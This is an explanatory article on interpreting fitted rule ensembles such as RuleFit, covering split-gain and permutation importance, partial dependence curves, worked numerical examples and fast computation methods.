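# Variable importance and partial dependence in fitted rule ensembles

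## What a rule ensemble is and why it needs summaries

A rule ensemble is a statistical model made of many if-then rules. Each rule is a yes/no condition on one or more inputs and has a fixed weight, and the model predicts by adding up the weights of the rules that a case meets. Most people can read a single rule without training, which is the main attraction of these models. A whole ensemble is harder to understand because it often contains more than a hundred rules, many of which concern the same inputs. Analysts therefore summarise it, commonly with variable importance, a score for how much an input matters to the model, and partial dependence, a curve of the average prediction as one input changes.

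A predictive model is a formula that takes known facts about a case (the inputs) and returns a guess at an unknown one (the output). For example, it might predict a neighbourhood's median house price from its tax rate and the size of its houses. A learning algorithm works out the formula from training cases, where both inputs and output are recorded, and the result is the fitted model. The fitted model approximates the target function, which nobody can observe directly. *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines the target function as the formula with the smallest average error over all the cases to be predicted, under the analyst's chosen measure of error. Even the target function has some error, since two neighbourhoods can have identical inputs and different prices.

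### From decision trees to rules

A decision tree predicts by sorting cases into groups, called nodes, with a series of yes/no questions, called splits. Fokkema and Strobl (2019), in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data*, show a small tree with two inputs, here called *a* and *b*. The first split is whether *a* exceeds 8. Cases above 8 get the prediction 9. The rest are split by whether *b* exceeds 10. Those above 10 get the prediction 5, and the others get 2. Each prediction is the average output of the training cases in that group. The algorithm that grows the tree tries the possible splits of a node, keeps the one that most improves the predictions, and repeats this on each of the two new nodes.

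Every node below the top one corresponds to a rule, which joins the answers on the path to that node with "and". The rule for the group with prediction 2, for example, is "*a* is at most 8 and *b* is at most 10". A rule has the value 1 for a case that meets all its conditions and 0 for any other case. When its value is 1, the rule "fires". Intermediate groups have rules too, so a tree with *t* end groups yields 2(*t* − 1) rules, which is four for this tree.

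A weighted sum of rules can reproduce the tree exactly. One such sum starts from 5, subtracts 3 if "*a* at most 8 and *b* at most 10" fires, and adds 4 if "*a* above 8" fires. Fokkema and Strobl point out that other sums give the same predictions, such as one that starts from 2, adds 3 if "*a* at most 8 and *b* above 10" fires, and adds 7 if "*a* above 8" fires. The weight on "*a* above 8" is 4 in the first sum and 7 in the second. A rule's weight is a difference from the predictions that the other terms produce, so it means little until one knows those terms.

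Friedman and Popescu give the example of a rule that fires for a person who is at least 18 and under 34, is single or lives with a partner outside marriage, and rents their home. When the rule fires, the odds that the person goes to bars and night clubs are higher. A rule's support is the share of training cases for which it fires, so if 50 out of 1,000 people in the training data fit this description, the support is 0.05.

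The best-known method for fitting a rule ensemble is RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu introduced. It grows hundreds of trees, turns their nodes into rules, and then fits all the weights together with the lasso, a kind of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to zero. The finished model has the form

$$F(x) = a_0 + \sum_k a_k\, r_k(x) + \sum_j b_j\, l_j(x_j)$$

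Here $a_0$ is a constant, each $r_k$ is a rule with weight $a_k$, and each $l_j$ is a linear term with slope $b_j$. A linear term is an input that enters the formula directly, with its values capped at set quantiles (for instance, 2.5% and 97.5%) so that a few extreme cases cannot dominate. Friedman and Popescu added these terms because each rule makes the prediction jump at a threshold, so it takes many rules to approximate a straight line.

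### A small worked model

The following ensemble has three inputs and only three terms besides the constant. It is the worked model from here on.

$$F(x) = 10 + 6\,r_1(x) + 2\,r_2(x) - 3x_2$$

The rule $r_1$ fires when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both above 0.5, and $r_2$ fires when $x_3$ is above 0.8. All three inputs are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, so the support of $r_1$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the support of $r_2$ is 0.20. The average of $x_2$ is 0.5, so the mean prediction is 10 + 6 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.5 = 10.4.

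When $x_1$ = 0.8, $x_2$ = 0.6 and $x_3$ = 0.9, both rules fire and the prediction is 10 + 6 + 2 − 1.8 = 16.2. When $x_1$ = 0.3, $x_2$ = 0.9 and $x_3$ = 0.5, neither rule fires and the prediction is 10 − 2.7 = 7.3.

Four ideas from basic statistics come up constantly in work on these models.

The standard deviation of a quantity is its typical distance from its average. For a rule with support *s*, it equals $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. This is largest, at 0.5, when the rule fires for half the cases, and zero when it always or never fires. The standard deviation is 0.43 for $r_1$, 0.40 for $r_2$ and 0.29 for the input $x_2$.

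Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The inputs of the worked model are uncorrelated with one another, but some of its terms are correlated. For example, the rule $r_1$ can fire only when $x_2$ is high, and its correlation with $x_2$ is exactly 0.5. Terms that involve the same input are usually correlated, even when the inputs are not.

Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. In the worked model, raising $x_2$ from 0.4 to 0.6 with the other inputs fixed increases the prediction by 5.4 if $x_1$ is 0.8, because the rule starts to fire. If $x_1$ is 0.3, only the linear term responds and the prediction falls by 0.6. The input $x_3$ doesn't interact with any other, because the prediction rises by 2 when $x_3$ crosses 0.8, whatever the other inputs are.

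Centring means subtracting the average, so that an average value becomes zero. The centred predictions for the two cases above are +5.8 and −3.1. One can also centre an input. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) predict Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese-language grades, after subtracting the average of 12.55 from the latter. The constant in their formula, 10.46, is therefore the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil with an average Portuguese-language grade.

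### Why readable parts add up to an unreadable model

Friedman recalled the reasoning behind RuleFit in *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman* (2015). An ensemble is basically a linear model, and people can interpret a linear model as long as they can interpret its terms, so he broke the trees into rules simple enough to read. The worked model supports this reasoning, but larger ensembles mostly don't, most obviously because they have so many rules.

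Friedman and Popescu tested RuleFit on an artificial problem with 5,000 cases and 100 inputs, only eight of which affected the output. The fitted model kept 351 terms with non-zero weights. On the Boston housing data, a standard test set with 506 neighbourhoods and 13 inputs, it kept 215. More recently, Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, ran RuleFit on 40 datasets and counted 131 active terms on average. XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many trees, used 1,708 end groups and did slightly better. Its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 0.917 against RuleFit's 0.912.

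A rule ensemble is much smaller than the tree ensembles it competes with, but it is still too long to take in. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) limits its experiments to 25 rules so that a person can examine them by hand, and RuleFit's average of 131 terms is about five times that. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) points out that the length of a rule ensemble's rules matters as well as their number. According to Krishnamoorthy, the RuleFit rules in the 40-dataset comparison typically had three or four conditions each.

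Overlap among the rules is probably a worse problem than length. Friedman and Popescu list the nine most important terms of the Boston model, and five of them are rules about the number of rooms. One adds 2.26, in thousands of dollars, if there are more than 6.62 rooms and the nitric oxide level is below 0.67. Another adds 1.30 under nearly the same condition, with 6.64 in place of 6.62. In a neighbourhood with low pollution, a pupil–teacher ratio of 17, a tax rate of 300 and a location well away from the employment centres, raising the number of rooms from 6.5 to 7.5 makes four of the five rules begin to fire and the fifth, which has a negative weight, stop. The prediction rises by 2.26 + 1.30 + 2.58 + 2.15 + 2.27 = 10.56, or about $10,600. None of those weights is above 2.6, so a reader who looked at the rules one at a time would badly underestimate the effect of rooms. The sum also leaves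 out the other 206 terms, some of which may involve rooms.

Short models have the same problem. Fokkema and Strobl fitted a six-rule ensemble that predicts whether a person's depression will still be present after two years. Four of the rules describe the same condition, severe symptoms that have lasted a large part of the past four years, with slightly different thresholds. For a patient who meets all four, the weights add up to 0.554, more than twice the largest single weight of 0.246.

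Overlapping rules can also work against each other. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) reports two RuleFit rules from a dataset of crab measurements that use the same three inputs with slightly different thresholds. Each fires for 38 training cases, and 36 of those cases are the same. One rule has a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17, so their combined effect on the shared cases is −1.06, which the model doesn't list. Across five datasets, the average number of rules that fired for each new case ranged from 6.7 to 19.2, and the maximum was 35. Krishnamoorthy chose the crab example to motivate a rival method and used a single split of each dataset, so it is unclear how common such direct conflicts are. The guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists "rule overlap" as RuleFit's main drawback, because one patient may trigger several rules that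 disagree.

Friedman and Popescu warn that cancellation can also make two inputs appear to interact when they don't. Suppose an ensemble has one rule that adds 6 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both above 0.5, and another that adds 6 when $x_1$ is above 0.5 and $x_2$ is not. Each rule contains both inputs, which suggests an interaction, but together they add 6 whenever $x_1$ is above 0.5, regardless of $x_2$. Finding this out requires examining the whole formula, which nobody can do by eye with a few hundred terms.

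### The formula, its accuracy and the world

Someone studying a fitted ensemble may want to know what the formula does, how accurate it is, or whether the world behaves the way the formula does. People often confuse these three questions.

A reader can calculate what the formula does without outcome data, such as the 5.4 rise in the worked model's prediction in the example above. Importance scores and partial dependence curves mostly describe how the formula behaves. Measuring accuracy requires comparing predictions with outcomes, preferably for cases not used in the fitting. The worked model has no accuracy to measure because it was not fitted to data.

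The hardest question to settle is whether the world behaves like the formula, since that depends on how close the fitted model is to the target function. Friedman and Popescu could check this for their artificial problem because they had written the target function themselves. On 50,000 new cases, the 351-term model's average absolute error was 0.49 times the error from always guessing the median. Much of that error came from random noise in the outputs. Measured against the target function, on a similar scale, the error was only 0.18. With real data, an analyst can estimate the error in predicting outputs but can't compute the error against the target function, which is unknown.

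Researchers often overlook this gap. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular tools for explaining a model's predictions, and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. In their simulations, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to match the true relationships, and models with nearly equal accuracy could produce markedly different explanations. They did not test rule ensembles, but many other models might also fit the same data about as well as a given rule ensemble. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from making a scientific inference from it, and add that, without further assumptions, even a sound inference of this kind reveals only associations. The Boston rules link more rooms to higher prices, but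 nobody can work out from them what a neighbourhood's houses would sell for if their owners added rooms.

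## Split gains, shuffled inputs and averaged curves, 1984 to 2001

When RuleFit appeared, analysts already had three tools for summarising a model too large to read. Split gain scores an input by how much its splits improved a tree while the tree was growing. Permutation importance scores it by how much shuffling its values raises the model's error. Partial dependence gives a curve rather than a score. Permutation importance and partial dependence work for rule ensembles almost unchanged, but split gain doesn't, even though RuleFit gets its rules from trees.

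### Split gain

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone proposed split gain in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. Before a split, a tree predicts the node's average output for every case in the node. After the split, each case gets the average of its own side. The gain is the drop in squared error that results, and an input's score is the sum of the gains of all the splits that use it. If a share $p$ of the node's cases goes left and the rest goes right, the average squared error in the node falls by

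$$p(1-p)\,(\bar y_{\text{left}} - \bar y_{\text{right}})^2$$

Suppose we fit a tree to a very large number of cases whose outputs are exactly the worked model's predictions. The best first split is at $x_1$ = 0.5. It separates an average of 8.9 from an average of 11.9, so it gains 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 2.25. The best first split on $x_3$ would have gained 0.64, and the best on $x_2$ only 0.56. Among the cases with $x_1$ above 0.5, the best next split is at $x_2$ = 0.5, where the two averages are 9.65 and 14.15. That gains 5.06 within the node, or 2.53 overall, because the node holds half the cases. Among the cases with $x_1$ at most 0.5, the best split is on $x_3$ and gains 0.32 overall. If the tree stops there, the scores are 2.25 for $x_1$, 2.53 for $x_2$ and 0.32 for $x_3$.

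These scores depend heavily on the order of the splits. If the tree had split on $x_2$ first and on $x_1$ below it, $x_1$ would have scored 4.50 and $x_2$ 0.56. Most of the gain comes from the rule $r_1$, which uses both inputs, and the input split second is credited with most of it.

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, extended split gain to boosting, a method that adds up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. He averaged the scores over all $M$ trees:

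$$I_j^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{\text{splits on } x_j \text{ in tree } m} \text{gain}$$

The 1984 book used the sum itself as the score. Friedman took the square root, which has the same units as the output, and then rescaled the scores so that the largest was 100. On that scale, the scores for the first tree above are 100 for $x_2$, 94 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_3$.

For a smooth model, he would have preferred to measure importance by the square root of the product of the average squared slope in the direction of $x_j$ and the variance of $x_j$. A tree's predictions are flat between jumps and have no useful slope, so he used the gains instead. He admitted that the motivation was purely heuristic and offered a small simulation as partial support. The target was a linear function of ten inputs, with coefficients of size 1 to 10 and alternating signs, and the outputs contained as much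 noise as signal. The scores ranked the inputs correctly in all ten random samples. The input with a coefficient of size 5 averaged 51.7 and the input with a coefficient of size 1 averaged 13.0, where perfect scores would have been 50 and 10. The result is good, but the problem was easy because the inputs were uncorrelated and did not interact.

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a tree may keep splitting on one and never on the other, which then scores close to zero. The 1984 book dealt with this by also crediting surrogate splits, which are splits on other inputs that sort the cases in nearly the same way. Friedman thought this less necessary in boosting, where hundreds of trees give every input many chances to be chosen. The score is also biased towards inputs with many distinct values, because a tree tries every possible split of every input and keeps the best, which gives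 those inputs more chances to look useful by luck. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, describe this bias and propose a correction. They note that the score is also called Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity.

None of these corrections makes split gain suitable for a rule ensemble. RuleFit keeps only the conditions from its trees and discards their predictions, because the lasso fits a new weight for each rule. The four-group tree above yields six rules. If the lasso keeps only "$x_1$ above 0.5 and $x_2$ above 0.5", the final model has no rule about $x_1$ alone, but the score for $x_1$ would still include the gain of 2.25 from the top split. The score for $x_3$ would come from a split that the final model doesn't use.

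Friedman and Popescu report that the lasso usually sets 80% to 90% of the weights to zero. Their default settings produce about 2,000 rules from 333 trees, and the lasso kept at most 351 of those rules on the artificial problem with 100 inputs. Under these settings, each new tree takes account of only 1% of each earlier tree's predictions, so the early trees learn from almost the same outputs, and the gains for a single pattern add up across many of them. Linear terms have no splits, so the term $-3x_2$ in the worked model has no gain, however much it changes the predictions.

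### Permutation importance

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced a score that doesn't depend on how the algorithm built the model. A random forest is a collection of trees that vote on the prediction. Each tree is grown on its own random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about a third don't appear at all. Breiman called the missing cases out-of-bag. The tree wasn't trained on them, so they can be used to test it without setting data aside.

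To score an input, the program takes each tree's out-of-bag cases, shuffles that input's values among them and runs the altered cases down the tree. For each training case, it then takes the majority vote of the trees that weren't trained on it, and computes the error rate against the true classes. Breiman reported the percentage by which this rate exceeds the ordinary out-of-bag rate.

Breiman tested his shuffling score on a forest that predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest using only that vote had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest using all 16, so in this case the high score identified an input that was sufficient by itself.

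In the diabetes data (768 cases, eight inputs), input 2 had the highest score, followed by inputs 8 and 6. A forest using only input 2 had an error rate of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all eight. Adding input 8 to input 2 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-scoring input 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to input 8 carrying some of the same information as input 2. Two identical inputs would be picked about equally often in a forest and would score the same, but the second would not improve a model that already had the first. The score measures how much the fitted model relies on an input, not how much the input would improve a smaller model.

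For numerical outputs, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, give the score as a difference between two average squared errors:

$$I(x_j) = E\big[(y - F(x_{(j)}))^2\big] - E\big[(y - F(x))^2\big]$$

Here $x_{(j)}$ is the case with its $j$-th input replaced by an independent draw from the same distribution. The formula isn't specific to trees, so it also suits a rule ensemble. Out-of-bag scoring is harder to transfer because, although RuleFit grows its trees on subsamples, the lasso fits the weights to all the training cases at once. Scoring on unseen cases therefore requires holding some out of the fitting entirely.

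The worked model has no data, but we can assume that the true outputs equal its predictions plus independent noise. The noise then adds the same amount to the errors before and after shuffling, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the score is the average squared change in the prediction.

- **Shuffling $x_1$** changes the prediction only if the old and new values lie on opposite sides of 0.5 and $x_2$ is above 0.5. Each has probability 0.5. The prediction then moves by 6, so the score is 0.25 × 36 = 9.0.
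- **Shuffling $x_2$** has a different effect in each half of the data. When $x_1$ is at most 0.5, only the linear term responds and the average squared change is 1.5. When $x_1$ is above 0.5, the rule responds as well and the average is 10.5. The score is the mean of the two, 6.0.
- **Shuffling $x_3$** moves the prediction by 2 if the old and new values lie on opposite sides of 0.8, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The score is 0.32 × 4 = 1.28.

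Permutation importance thus ranks $x_1$ clearly above $x_2$, while the greedily grown tree ranked $x_2$ higher. The scores can't be added to give a total, because those for $x_1$ and $x_2$ both include the effect of $r_1$. They are in squared units of the output, and percentages like those Breiman reported depend on the noise. If the noise has variance 4, shuffling $x_1$ raises the error from 4 to 13, or by 225%. With variance 1, the same model's error rises by 900%.

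Shuffling an input also breaks its link with the other inputs, which makes the score unreliable when inputs are correlated.

### Partial dependence

Neither score gives the direction or the shape of an input's effect. Friedman's 2001 paper, which averaged split gains over boosted trees, also introduced partial dependence for this purpose. The partial dependence of a model on an input $x_j$ is

$$F_j(v) = E\big[F(v,\, x_{\setminus j})\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(v,\, x_{i\setminus j})$$

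where $x_{\setminus j}$ stands for all the inputs except $x_j$, and the average runs over their joint distribution in the data. The computation follows directly from the formula:

1. Choose a value $v$ for the input.
2. Overwrite the input with $v$ in every training case, and leave the other inputs alone.
3. Compute the model's prediction for each altered case and take the average, which is the height of the curve at $v$.
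4. Repeat for every other value on the plot.

The two cases from the first section, (0.8, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.5), can serve as a tiny dataset. With $x_1$ set to 0.8 in both, the worked model predicts 16.2 and 13.3, which average 14.75. With $x_1$ set to 0.3, it predicts 10.2 and 7.3, which average 8.75, so the curve rises by 6 between $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_1 = 0.8$.

Partial dependence can also be defined for two inputs at once, which gives a surface. Friedman fitted a boosted ensemble to measurements of 13,317 garnets to predict their titanium content. Gallium and zirconium had the highest importance scores. The surface for the pair showed an interaction that their separate curves could not have shown. The prediction hardly depended on either element when the other was at its lowest, and depended on it more as the other increased.

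The procedure uses only the model's predictions, so it works for any model, but it takes a lot of computation. Evaluating one input's curve at $k$ values using $n$ training cases takes $kn$ predictions, and a surface for a pair of inputs on a $k$ by $k$ grid takes $k^2n$. For an ensemble of $T$ trees, each $D$ levels deep, curves for all $f$ inputs take on the order of $kfnTD$ steps. Friedman suggested using a subsample of the cases to save time.

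### The exact curve for a rule ensemble

A rule ensemble doesn't need this brute force, because the average has a simple closed form. A rule is a product of conditions, each worth 1 or 0. When the procedure overwrites $x_j$ with $v$, the condition on $x_j$ has the same value for every case and moves outside the average. What remains is the share of training cases that meet the rule's other conditions. Call this share $q_{kj}$ for rule $k$. Then

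$$F_j(v) = C + \sum_{k \text{ with } x_j} a_k\, q_{kj}\, I_{kj}(v) + b_j\, l_j(v)$$

where $I_{kj}(v)$ is 1 if $v$ meets the rule's condition on $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $C$ collects everything that doesn't involve $x_j$: the model's own constant, the weight times the support of each rule without $x_j$, and the average of each other linear term. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, derive the same expression for a tree, treating each end group as a weighted yes/no condition.

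Each rule that contains the input adds a step whose height is the rule's coefficient times the share of cases that meet its other conditions. A condition with both a lower and an upper limit gives a step up and a step back down. The linear term adds a sloping line that is flat beyond the quantiles where RuleFit caps the input. The result exactly equals the brute-force average if both use the same cases.

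In the worked model, the rule $r_1$ has a coefficient of 6, and half of all cases meet its condition on each input, so it adds a step of 3 to each of the curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Term | Curve for $x_1$ | Curve for $x_2$ | Curve for $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $6r_1$ | 3 if $x_1$ > 0.5, else 0 | 3 if $x_2$ > 0.5, else 0 | 1.5 |
| $2r_2$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 if $x_3$ > 0.8, else 0 |
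| $-3x_2$ | −1.5 | $-3x_2$ | −1.5 |
| Sum | 8.9, then 11.9 | 10.4 − 3$x_2$, plus 3 above 0.5 | 10, then 12 |

The curve for $x_1$ steps from 8.9 to 11.9 at 0.5, and the curve for $x_3$ steps from 10 to 12 at 0.8. The curve for $x_2$ falls from 10.4 to 8.9 as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 0.5, jumps to 11.9, and falls back to 10.4 at 1. All three average 10.4, the mean prediction, so centring subtracts 10.4 from each.

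The curve for an input adds up all the rules that contain it, which deals with the overlap that makes long ensembles hard to read. Near-duplicate rules, like the Boston rules on the number of rooms, become neighbouring steps in a single curve, and rules that cancel each other also cancel in the curve. In the first section, two rules on $x_1$ and $x_2$ together added 6 whenever $x_1$ was above 0.5. Each rule adds a step of 3 to the curve for $x_1$, giving the correct total of 6. In the curve for $x_2$, one rule adds 3 above the threshold and the other adds 3 below it, so the curve is flat.

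Averaging can hide how individual cases respond. In the worked model, the averaged curve for $x_1$ has a step of 3, but the prediction changes by 6 for half of the cases and not at all for the rest. If $r_1$ required $x_2$ to be above 0.95 instead of 0.5, the step would shrink to 0.3, and a reader could easily miss an effect of 6 on one case in twenty. Friedman anticipated this and suggested computing the curve for a few randomly chosen cases to see how far they differ from the average. Later work developed this idea into individual curves.

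### Models without interactions

For an input that doesn't interact with any other, the average hides nothing. The model is then a sum $F(x) = f_j(x_j) + g(x_{\setminus j})$, where $g$ doesn't involve $x_j$, and its partial dependence is

$$F_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f_j(v) + g(x_{i\setminus j})\big] = f_j(v) + \text{a constant}$$

The curve is the input's own function plus a constant. The derivation does not assume that the inputs are independent, so the result holds whatever their correlations. It applies only to the fitted model, however, and correlation may still have led the lasso to give one input the weight that belonged to another.

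Friedman rejected the obvious alternative, averaging the predictions of training cases whose $x_j$ is close to $v$, because it lacks this property. Suppose that $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the worked model were always equal. The partial dependence on $x_3$ would still be a single step from 10 to 12, because the terms in $x_1$ and $x_2$ average out as before. The average prediction among cases with a given $x_3$ would follow 10 − 3$x_3$, with jumps of 3 at 0.5 and 2 at 0.8. The slope and the jump at 0.5 both come from the terms in $x_2$.

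Friedman's second dataset consisted of 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the task was to predict income from 13 other answers. Trees with a single split, which can't represent interactions, had a relative error of 0.60, and trees with 21 end groups reduced it only to 0.59. He therefore kept the single-split model, whose curves fully describe each input's contribution. Predicted income rose with age up to the 45–54 group and then fell.

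Friedman showed that partial dependence also gets the shape right when the model is a product of one function of $x_j$ and another of the remaining inputs. The curve is then the function of $x_j$ multiplied by the average of the other factor. A single rule is such a product, so $r_1$ gives a step in the right place but half as high as its coefficient. If the other factor averages zero, the curve is flat however strong the effect of $x_j$ is.

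Gregorutti and colleagues prove a matching result for permutation importance. If the true function is a sum of one function per input, the score for $x_j$ is twice the variance of that input's own function, again whatever the correlations. The curve for $x_3$ is 12 for a fifth of the cases and 10 for the rest, so its variance is 0.64 and its score is 1.28. The same calculation gives 4.5 for $x_1$, against a score of 9.0, and 1.5 for $x_2$, against 6.0. Both fall short by 4.5 because the separate curves average out the interaction in $r_1$, which shuffling detects.

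### Faster computation

Brute force is still the standard method in scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, and it gets very slow on large datasets. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, timed it on a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 inputs, using an ensemble of 100 trees up to six levels deep. Computing five plotted values per input took about 938 million predictions and 58.5 minutes.

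In 2001 Friedman proposed a shortcut for trees that computes the curve without a pass through the data. It starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on the plotted input, it takes the branch that fits the plotted value. At any other split, it takes both branches and multiplies the weight by the fraction of training cases that went each way. The curve's height is the weighted sum of the predictions in the leaves it reaches. This is very fast, but the fractions at each split are based only on the training cases that passed the splits above it.

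Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the worked model were correlated, so that 80% of the cases with $x_1$ above 0.5 also had $x_2$ above 0.5, against 50% of all cases. The exact step for $x_1$ is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If a tree represents $6r_1$ by splitting on $x_1$ first and then on $x_2$, the shortcut gives a step of 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. A tree that splits on $x_2$ first makes the same predictions for every case, but the shortcut gives it the correct step of 3.

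Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of inconsistency persists with more data, then looked for it in 96 real datasets. They split each model's predictions into main effects and interactions and measured the importance of the largest parts, using both the shortcut and an exact method. The results differed by more than 30% in 33 datasets. Computing exact averages over a random subsample instead reduced that number to 18 for subsamples of 50 cases and nine for subsamples of 100. Subsampling therefore seems a better way to save time than the shortcut, despite the sampling error.

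Their exact method, FastPD, sends the data down each tree once and stores, for every end group, the cases that would have reached it if the tree had ignored its splits on a given set of inputs. The shares of cases in these groups are the $q_{kj}$ of the closed form, extended to sets of inputs, so the curve at any value can then be computed by looking them up. The running time grows with the number of plotted points plus the number of data cases, while that of brute force grows with their product. With 8,000 of each, seven inputs and 20 trees, brute force took 13,722 seconds to compute the partial dependence on every possible set of inputs, and FastPD took 1.26 seconds.

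Woodelf++, the 2026 algorithm, goes further by treating each path from the top of a tree to an end group separately, much as RuleFit turns a path into a rule. On the fraud data, it computed the curves for all 397 inputs in 14.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, about 240 times faster than scikit-learn and nearly seven times faster than FastPD.

| Curves for all inputs | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
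|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud data, 5 values per input | 58.5 min | 99 s | 14.5 s |
| Fraud data, 10 values per input | 112.4 min | 99 s | 15.2 s |
| Network-intrusion data (4.9 million rows, 127 inputs), 5 values per input | 72.1 min | 520 s | 95.6 s |

Wettenstein and colleagues report much larger speedups, up to five orders of magnitude, based on estimates. To compute the surfaces for all pairs of inputs in the fraud data, Woodelf++ took 19 seconds. They timed scikit-learn on ten pairs and extrapolated to an estimated 35 days for all of them. The advantage disappears on small problems. With 353 cases, ten inputs and five values per input, scikit-learn took 0.25 seconds and Woodelf++ took 0.39. The running time of Woodelf++ roughly doubles with each extra level of tree depth.

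The speed makes it practical to compute the curve at every point where it can change. A tree ensemble's curve is flat between neighbouring split thresholds, so it only needs to be computed at the thresholds. The transaction amount in the fraud data had 66 thresholds, and a plot with 100 evenly spaced values still missed the exact position of some jumps. A rule ensemble's curve is also flat between thresholds, unless linear terms make it slope.

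Neither group timed rule ensembles. These hardly need a special algorithm, because their rules are already in the form that FastPD and Woodelf++ have to extract from trees. One pass over the data gives every share $q_{kj}$. A case that meets all of a rule's conditions counts towards the share for each input in the rule. A case that fails on exactly one input counts towards the share for that input alone, and a case that fails on two or more counts towards none. For Friedman and Popescu's model, with 351 terms and 5,000 training cases, this takes about 1.8 million term evaluations, however many values the analyst plots. Brute force would need 100 times as many for a single curve with 100 values.

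## Importance scores for rules and inputs, 2003 to 2008

Split gain fails for a rule ensemble because it scores trees that the final model no longer contains. Friedman and Popescu scored the final model instead. A rule ensemble is a linear model, so they could rank its terms the way analysts commonly rank predictors in linear models, by the absolute value of the coefficient times the predictor's standard deviation. Deriving input scores from rule scores is harder, because one rule may contain several inputs, and one input may appear in terms that change the prediction in opposite directions.

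### How RuleFit makes its rules

Friedman and Popescu worked out how to grow the trees in a 2003 technical report. Friedman's *Separating Signal from Background Using Ensembles of Rules* presented rule ensembles to particle physicists, who call the conditions in a rule "cuts", and the full account of RuleFit followed in 2008. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every training case the same constant prediction.
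2. Draw a random subsample of the $N$ training cases. Its size is either $N/2$ or $100 + 6\sqrt{N}$, whichever is smaller. This comes to 524 of the 5,000 cases in the artificial problem and 235 of the 506 Boston neighbourhoods.
3. Pick a random tree size and grow a tree of that size on the subsample, to predict what the earlier trees have left unexplained.
4. Add 1% of the new tree's predictions to the running total, and return to step 2 until there are 333 trees.
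5. Turn the trees into rules and fit all the weights together with the lasso.

The small subsamples make the trees differ from one another, which gives the lasso a wider choice of rules.

The number of leaves in each tree is 2 plus a random number from an exponential distribution, rounded down. At the default setting, about 39% of the trees have only two leaves, 24% have three, and 14% have six or more. A tree with two leaves makes a single split, so each of its rules contains one input. Only larger trees produce the rules with several inputs that are needed to capture interactions. In the artificial problem, RuleFit's error against the target function rose from 0.18 to 0.43 with two-leaf trees only, and to 0.58 with linear terms only. Larger trees don't always help, because when the number of rules is fixed, long rules replace short ones, which are better at capturing the effects of single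 inputs.

### Why the scale of a term matters

The lasso chooses the weights that minimise the training error plus a penalty:

$$\sum_i L\big(y_i, F(x_i)\big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_k |a_k| + \sum_j |b_j|\Big)$$

Here $L$ measures the error on one case and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. RuleFit uses the $\lambda$ with the lowest estimated error on cases not used in the fit.

The penalty depends on the size of the coefficients, so the scale of each term matters. A rule that fires for half the cases has a standard deviation of 0.5, so with a coefficient of 2 its contribution to the predictions has a standard deviation of 1. A rule that fires for 1% of the cases needs a coefficient of about 10 to contribute as much, which adds five times as much to the penalty.

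Analysts often remove this difference by dividing each predictor by its standard deviation, but Friedman and Popescu deliberately left the rules unscaled. In a sample of 500, a rule with a support of 1% depends on five cases, which can easily differ from the rest by chance. A rule that fires for 99% of the cases has the same problem, because its coefficient depends on the five cases for which it doesn't fire. Leaving the rules unscaled penalizes such rules more heavily, so it is harder for them to enter the model.

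Linear terms need scaling because the units of an input are arbitrary. Recording a tax in cents instead of dollars would make its slope 100 times smaller and so almost exempt it from the penalty. RuleFit therefore divides each linear term by its standard deviation and multiplies it by 0.4 before the fit, then converts the slope back afterwards. The factor 0.4 is the average standard deviation of a rule whose support is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 (exactly, $\pi/8 \approx 0.39$). *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) gets the same factor by averaging the variance instead, which gives 1/6, and taking the square root, which is about 0.41. With this scaling, the penalty affects a linear term as much as a rule that fires for 20% or 80% of the cases.

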